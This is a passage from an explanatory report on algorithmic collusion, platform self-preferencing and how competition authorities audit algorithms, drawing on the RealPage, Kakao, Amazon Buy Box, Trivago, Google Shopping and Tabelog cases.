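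High acceptance of the software's recommendations makes it harder to argue that the hotels decided for themselves, but it doesn't show that the software coordinated them, since hotels might accept good advice just as readily. The Justice Department is more specific in its case against RealPage, where it identifies confidential data from one landlord that was used to set another's price. The hotel customers alleged that one party had ended up with information about different hotels' pricing strategies. Many room prices are also visible to anyone who starts a booking, unlike the terms of signed leases or renewal offers. The OECD's account dates from May 2023, when the hotel lawsuit was still under way, so it covers the customers' allegations but not the courts' rulings.

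European authorities have reached different results in cases on shared software. In the *Proptech* case, Spain's authority fined estate agencies that had used common brokerage software to coordinate prices. In France, a June 2018 complaint alleged that a supplier's pricing software had enabled competing car manufacturers to coordinate the prices of spare parts, but the case ended in November 2022 without a fine or finding of wrongdoing.

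BIAC, the employers' body, warned the 2023 roundtable against overzealous enforcement. The French companies had spent more than four years under suspicion, which gives some support to the warning. A ban on shared pricing software would also prohibit programs that use only the customer's own data. Capobianco and Westrik suggested that authorities identify markets where firms use outside suppliers' pricing software. That seems a good way to choose where to investigate, as long as authorities then check how the software uses each customer's data.

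### Kakao's taxis and Amazon's Buy Box

Self-preferencing cases don't require proof of an agreement, because a single dominant firm controls the algorithm. The usual concern is that the firm uses its strength in one market to shut out rivals in another.

Kakao Mobility runs a Korean taxi app that lets passengers call any taxi. In 2019 it had 92.9% of the market for such calls. It also ran a taxi franchise, Kakao T Blue, whose drivers paid a fee for faster dispatch and other services. The franchise had only 14.2% of its market. The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) found that the app assigned passengers to franchise drivers before other drivers. The app also gave trips of less than a kilometre, which were less profitable, only to drivers outside the franchise. Franchise drivers earned more as a result, so others had a reason to join.

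By 2021 Kakao's share of the franchise market had risen to 73.7%, and rival franchises had trouble attracting drivers. Its share of general calls had also grown slightly, to 94.46%, which made it easier for Kakao to raise fees for drivers and passengers later. In February 2023 the KFTC ordered Kakao to change its conduct and fined it 25.7 billion won, about $20 million.

The rise from 14.2% to 73.7% doesn't measure the effect of the algorithm alone, because some drivers might have joined for the automatic payment and quality management that their fee also covered. The figures and the account of the algorithm come from the KFTC's 2023 decision. Kakao is a sound example of illegal self-preferencing only if the courts uphold that decision.

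Amazon's Buy Box is the part of a product page that shows one seller's offer with a button to buy it. Amazon chooses which offer appears, and its own retail business competes with outside sellers to be chosen. The European Commission began investigating how Amazon makes this choice in November 2020. It preliminarily concluded that Amazon dominated online marketplace services in at least Germany, France and Spain, and that its algorithm unduly favoured its own retail business and sellers who used its delivery services.

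An earlier investigation, from July 2019, concerned Amazon's use of confidential data about outside sellers on its marketplace, where Amazon also sold its own products in competition with them. RealPage also held confidential data from competing firms, but it didn't compete with them to rent out flats.

Amazon offered commitments to resolve both cases. It revised them after the Commission asked market participants for their views in the summer of 2022, and in December the Commission made them binding without reaching a final finding of abuse. For the Buy Box, Amazon promised to treat all sellers equally when it picks the winning offer. It also promised to show a second offer from another seller if the price or delivery differed enough. A shopper might see one offer at €20 with delivery tomorrow and another at €17 with delivery in four days. Because shoppers see both, the Commission doesn't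 have to decide which offer is better. The second offer helps rival sellers only if shoppers notice it, so the commitments provide for a review if it attracts too little attention.

### Whether to ban self-preferencing outright

Authorities can deal with self-preferencing case by case, as in these examples. The OECD background note also discusses banning the practice in general and separating the platform from the business that competes on it.

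Self-preferencing doesn't always harm consumers, which is the case against banning it. A marketplace may put its own offer first because the item would arrive a day earlier, and many shoppers would want it listed first. Martin Peitz, an economist cited in the background note, argues that an outright ban could hurt consumers in the long run because the regulator would in effect be choosing the market's design. A platform may also have less reason to develop a new service if it can't promote it.

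Case-by-case enforcement is slow. Kakao's franchise, once a small competitor, had almost three quarters of the market by the time the KFTC fined it. A fine doesn't bring back rivals that have left. Separation would remove the platform's motive to favour itself, though customers would lose any benefit from having one company run both services.

A narrower ban could allow a platform to rank its own products first as long as it applied the same criteria to everyone. If the KFTC's account is right, Kakao's dispatch rules would have broken such a ban, because they treated franchise and non-franchise drivers differently. Amazon's case would be harder, because a marketplace could give every seller the same credit for fast delivery while also selling the delivery service that makes the credit easiest to earn.

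## How authorities examine an algorithm

An authority doesn't always need to understand an algorithm to prove that a firm broke the law. In the British poster case, GB Eye's admission that it had agreed not to undercut Trod was enough. Emails can also be enough if managers discuss what they want a program to do. In a self-preferencing case there may be no such email, so officials have to find out how the ranking treats the firm's products and those of its rivals. In the OECD background note, Capobianco and Westrik cite the EU's Buy Box case and an Italian case about Amazon's delivery service as cases where officials had to do this.

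Authorities examine an algorithm through an algorithmic audit, which can cover its documents, outputs, code or data. The OECD executive summary suggests that they start with internal documents, then compare inputs with outputs, and ask for the algorithm itself only if necessary.

### From reading documents to running the code

A program's documentation may include its objective, the data it uses, test reports and pseudocode, which describes the program's steps in plain English. Officials can also interview the engineers. The documents and interviews show what the firm wanted the program to do and whether anyone noticed problems before launch. The program may have changed since then, particularly if it keeps learning from new data. For software from an outside supplier, Australia's delegate suggested looking at how the supplier describes the software's commercial benefits.

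Scraping means using a program to visit a website and record what it displays. An authority could collect the first ten results for thousands of searches and count how many belong to the platform. Scraping needs no help from the firm, so in that respect it is less intrusive than a demand for documents, and officials can do it before they open a formal investigation. But a small change in the site's layout can break the scraper, and the count doesn't explain the order of the results.

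Officials can also use programs that browse as invented customers. If two invented customers differ only in location and see different prices, location is the likely reason. Real customers may behave differently, so some researchers recruit volunteers whose browsers record what they see.

In a black-box test, officials compare what goes into a program with what comes out, without looking inside. They learn more by using the firm's records than by scraping its website, because the records include inputs that the website doesn't display, such as a seller's payments to the platform. The test might show that sellers who use the platform's delivery service rank higher, but officials can't easily tell from it whether the program rewards the service itself or something that goes with it, such as faster delivery.

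Reading the source code can reveal a rule that treats firms differently, but it is slow and doesn't show how the program behaves in a market with real customers and rivals. With machine learning, the code may reveal only the objective, because the program's behaviour also depends on what it has learned from data.

The most demanding method is to run the code on inputs that officials choose. Suppose a ranking program gives a bonus to the platform's own products, but only when more than 50 units are in stock. Someone who has read the code would know to compare the results for 50 and 51 units, while an outsider might never try it. Even so, no one can test every combination of inputs, since a program with ten inputs that can each take ten values has 10 billion of them.

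Other tools are meant to explain single decisions by complex programs. One of them, LIME, fits a simple model to the program's behaviour close to the decision. If pricing software recommends €80 for a hotel room, LIME can estimate which inputs mattered most for that price. That estimate may not hold for a room at €200. In 2023 Capobianco and Westrik found no method that could completely explain the most complex models.

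Large online companies regularly test changes on random groups of users, and an authority can ask for the results. If a marketplace once moved its own product from third place to first for a random half of its customers, the authority could use the records to measure how much position alone affected sales.

### Why a ranking is easier to audit than collusion

An auditor examining a single firm's ranking can change one input at a time. If two offers have the same price, delivery time and reviews, and the platform's own offer always comes first, ownership is the likely explanation.

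Collusion depends on how several firms' programs respond to each other. An authority would need the code and data of every firm, and might find only an instruction to maximise profit. Capobianco and Westrik warn that an authority could see prices rise across a market and still be unable to tell which programs were responsible. It could run the programs together in a simulation, but the Q-learning programs that Calvano and colleagues tested behaved very differently when paired with new partners. Japan's competition authority is more optimistic and thinks examining algorithms could help in collusion cases too.

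Shared pricing software such as RealPage's should be easier to audit than separate programs, because one supplier holds the code and its customers' data.

### The Australian Trivago case

The background note's most detailed example of a code review comes from consumer protection law. Trivago compares hotel prices from different booking sites. In Australia, it advertised an easy way to find a hotel "for the best price", and its website highlighted one offer per hotel in large green type. Booking sites bid on how much to pay Trivago for each click on their offers. In August 2018, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Trivago, alleging that it chose the highlighted offer mainly by the size of this payment.

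The ACCC's data scientists drafted the requests for source code, inputs and outputs, which the ACCC could demand under its compulsory powers. They read the code line by line and calculated simple statistics, which persuaded them that the case had merit.

Trivago's program scored each offer and highlighted the one with the highest score. Each side hired an expert to work out which inputs mattered most, using data from three dates and four cities. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020) sets out their very different answers.

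| Input | Importance according to Bajanov, for the ACCC | Importance according to Parkes, for Trivago |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per click | 52.9–59.2% | 33.8–44.8% |
| Price of the offer | 0.7–1.0% | 45.5–60.0% |
| Adjustment to the payment | 8.7–18.3% | 4.0–13.3% |

Bajanov trained a machine-learning model to predict which offer would win. Parkes changed the inputs to Trivago's scoring formula to see whether a different offer would win. Suppose three sites offer a room at $200, $201 and $202, and pay Trivago $1, $3 and $2 per click. The $201 offer wins. Over many such listings, the payment predicts the winner well but the price hardly does, because the serious contenders all charge about the same. But the winning site would probably lose if it raised its price to $260, so price matters a great deal by Parkes's method.

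Neither expert disputed the other's calculations. The judge decided he didn't have to choose between the methods, because they measured different things. Even by Parkes's method, the payment was the second most important input.

The experts did agree that the offer Trivago highlighted was not the cheapest in 66.8% of listings. They also agreed that when Trivago highlighted a more expensive offer, a difference in payment usually explained the choice better than anything else.

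The price differences were smaller than the 66.8% figure suggests. In 63.1% of listings, the highlighted offer was the cheapest or within 1% of the cheapest price, and in about 11% it cost over 10% more. The data included offers that Trivago had filtered out, for instance because the booking site's payment was too low, so some of the cheaper offers may never have appeared on the website.

Trivago adjusted each payment by a factor that depended heavily on a score for the booking site's web page. The company described the score as a measure of quality, but even with access to the code, neither expert could analyse how Trivago calculated it. No Trivago employee gave evidence, and the judge refused to rely on the company's description.

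The court found in January 2020 that Trivago had misled consumers, and Trivago lost its appeal that November. The penalty was A$44.7 million, according to the ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*.

The agreed figure was so useful because the ACCC had to prove only that Trivago had misled people about prices. In a competition case, the ACCC would also have had to show that the ranking harmed competition, and it couldn't have done that with a count of prices.

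### Google Shopping, Amazon in Italy and Kakaku.com

In its 2017 decision against Google, the European Commission found that Google displayed its own price comparison service prominently and demoted rival services in its search results. The Commission examined 5.2 terabytes of results from about 1.7 billion searches. These results could show where each service appeared, but not how much its position mattered. The Commission therefore also studied traffic and financial data, experiments and surveys on how visibility affects clicks, and answers to questionnaires it had sent to several hundred companies. The EU's Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal in September 2024.

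Italy's competition authority examined how Amazon scored sellers for the Buy Box and found in 2021 that sellers had a better chance of winning it if they bought Amazon's storage and delivery service. This left rival delivery companies with fewer customers to share their fixed costs. The score appeared to be a weighted sum of five variables, and an auditor can work out how much each variable in such a sum counts. If, say, Amazon delivery added 10 points and every euro off the price added 2, a seller using another delivery company would have to charge €5 less to get the same score. A program that combined hundreds of variables in more complicated ways would be much harder to assess.

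Access to the algorithm resolved less of the dispute in Japan's Kakaku.com case. The case was a private lawsuit, although Capobianco and Westrik attribute it to Japan's competition authority. Kakaku.com runs Tabelog, a restaurant review website, and changed the site's rating algorithm in May 2019. Hanryumura, which owns a Korean barbecue chain, sued because its restaurants' scores had fallen. The court asked Kakaku.com to disclose part of the algorithm, and the company reportedly showed it to Hanryumura. The law firm Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu calls this uncommon, since companies usually fight hard to keep their algorithms secret.

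The court also asked the competition authority for its opinion. According to Jones Day's *Algorithm Change Violates Japanese Antitrust Law* (2022), the authority argued that the change might be an abuse of Kakaku.com's superior bargaining power over restaurants that depended on the site. In June 2022 the Tokyo District Court awarded Hanryumura ¥38.4 million, about $286,000, because the algorithm uniformly lowered chain restaurants' scores. The Japan Times (2022) reported that the court still refused to stop Kakaku.com from using it.

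The Tokyo High Court overturned the award in 2024. It accepted that the change had lowered the ratings but considered it reasonable because it corrected a mismatch with consumers' perceptions. It also found little effect on competition between restaurants, the news site Nordot reported. Japan's Supreme Court has since dismissed Hanryumura's appeal, according to Particle.news' *Japan’s Top Court Rejects Appeal in Tabelog Ratings Dispute, Confirming Platform’s Win*. The OECD background note described the case as an abuse, which was accurate in 2023 but no longer is. The courts disagreed about whether Kakaku.com had a good reason for the change and how much the change affected competition, and examining the code could not settle either question.

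### The disagreement about method

The speakers at the 2023 roundtable disagreed about how much of an algorithm's workings an auditor needs to understand. O'Neil first asks whom the algorithm could harm, and how. She picks the most obvious concerns, chooses a measure for each and checks the results. If the results look bad, she recommends that the firm change the algorithm, without working out why it produced them.

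Suppose a marketplace's own products come first in 70% of searches but are the cheapest in only 40%. O'Neil's method would flag this as a possible harm. The marketplace might reply that its products arrive sooner. Calvano would check this by running the real algorithm in an artificial marketplace, with invented customers whose preferences he knows. He could list two products with the same price and delivery time and change only which one the marketplace owns. According to the OECD summary of discussion, he considered such experiments helpful in self-preferencing cases because a firm's intentions are hard to prove. He also proposed field experiments in real marketplaces.

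O'Neil objected that results from an artificial marketplace might not apply to a real one. This is a serious problem for an algorithm that relies on years of customer data, because invented customers have no such history.

BIAC, the employers' body, wanted authorities to start with the specification, the document in which people set out an algorithm's objective, inputs and outputs. In its written submission to the OECD, BIAC argued that the specification would often reveal whether a firm intended to collude or was just trying to maximise its profit. It said authorities should see the code only as a last resort, when serious evidence already points to a violation and less intrusive methods aren't available. Its main worry was that the code would leak, because an authority might be unable to reverse the financial damage.

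Reading an algorithm's specification takes little effort, and it would expose a firm that had written in a preference for its own products. It would have revealed nothing suspicious in Calvano's simulations, where the programs were designed only to maximise profit. BIAC would probably answer that firms using such programs haven't agreed to anything and so haven't broken the law. That is a fair point about collusion, but it doesn't apply to a dominant firm, whose ranking can shut out rivals whatever its specification contains.

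The Trivago case suggests that O'Neil's method is a good first step, because both sides accepted the simple count while their experts were still arguing about the mechanism. Calvano's experiments require more resources but are worthwhile when a firm has a plausible innocent explanation for the results.

Several authorities preferred to decide case by case how to examine an algorithm. Germany's delegate would start with internal documents and leave the code until later. Denmark's delegate had used scraping to reverse-engineer algorithms but found this difficult with complex ones. The delegate suggested running synthetic experiments or talking to the companies instead. The UK's delegate thought no technique was always the strongest.

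Gal suggested that the law could instead require firms, which know their software best, to prove that their algorithms cause no harm. But if Calvano is right that firms find it very hard to foresee their algorithms' effects, many firms with harmless algorithms might be unable to prove it.

### Staff and legal powers

Most of these methods require specialists. By the end of 2019, 11 of the 35 competition authorities in one survey (31%) had set up a data unit, a team of data scientists or technologists. In a second survey, 19 of 32 authorities (59%) had one in 2022. The 19 include the European Commission, which spreads this work over several teams.

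Authorities with a data unit may still have few data scientists. In 2022, data scientists made up 12% of non-administrative competition staff in Poland, 6% at the UK's CMA, 5% at the European Commission's competition department and 1% in France. Brazil, New Zealand and Switzerland reported a data unit but 0% data scientists. The figures aren't fully comparable, since Austria counted IT forensic staff and some of Mexico's data scientists were also lawyers or economists. Data scientists also work on mergers and market studies, so even fewer are available to audit algorithms.

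Smaller authorities could share specialists. Singapore has a central team of data scientists and software engineers that supports the whole government. An authority could also hire a commercial auditor such as O'Neil's firm, ORCAA.

Authorities usually have the legal power to request code, interview engineers and carry out dawn raids, which are unannounced inspections of a firm's premises. Turkey's delegate said its authority had been the first to examine how an algorithm worked during such a raid. BIAC concluded that authorities needed no new powers. The ACCC obtained Trivago's source code, which supports this conclusion, but Mexico's delegate said it was difficult to get information from foreign companies.

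Newer laws on digital markets are more explicit. Articles 21 and 23 of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, let the European Commission obtain and inspect any algorithms and data it needs to enforce the Act. The UK bill that became the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 went further, proposing to let the CMA make a firm perform a specified test or change how it treats some or all of its users.

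With such a power, the CMA could order a marketplace to show a random 1% of its customers a ranking that ignores who owns each product, then compare their purchases with everyone else's. This would be one of Calvano's field experiments, and because the customers would be real, O'Neil's objection to artificial marketplaces wouldn't apply.
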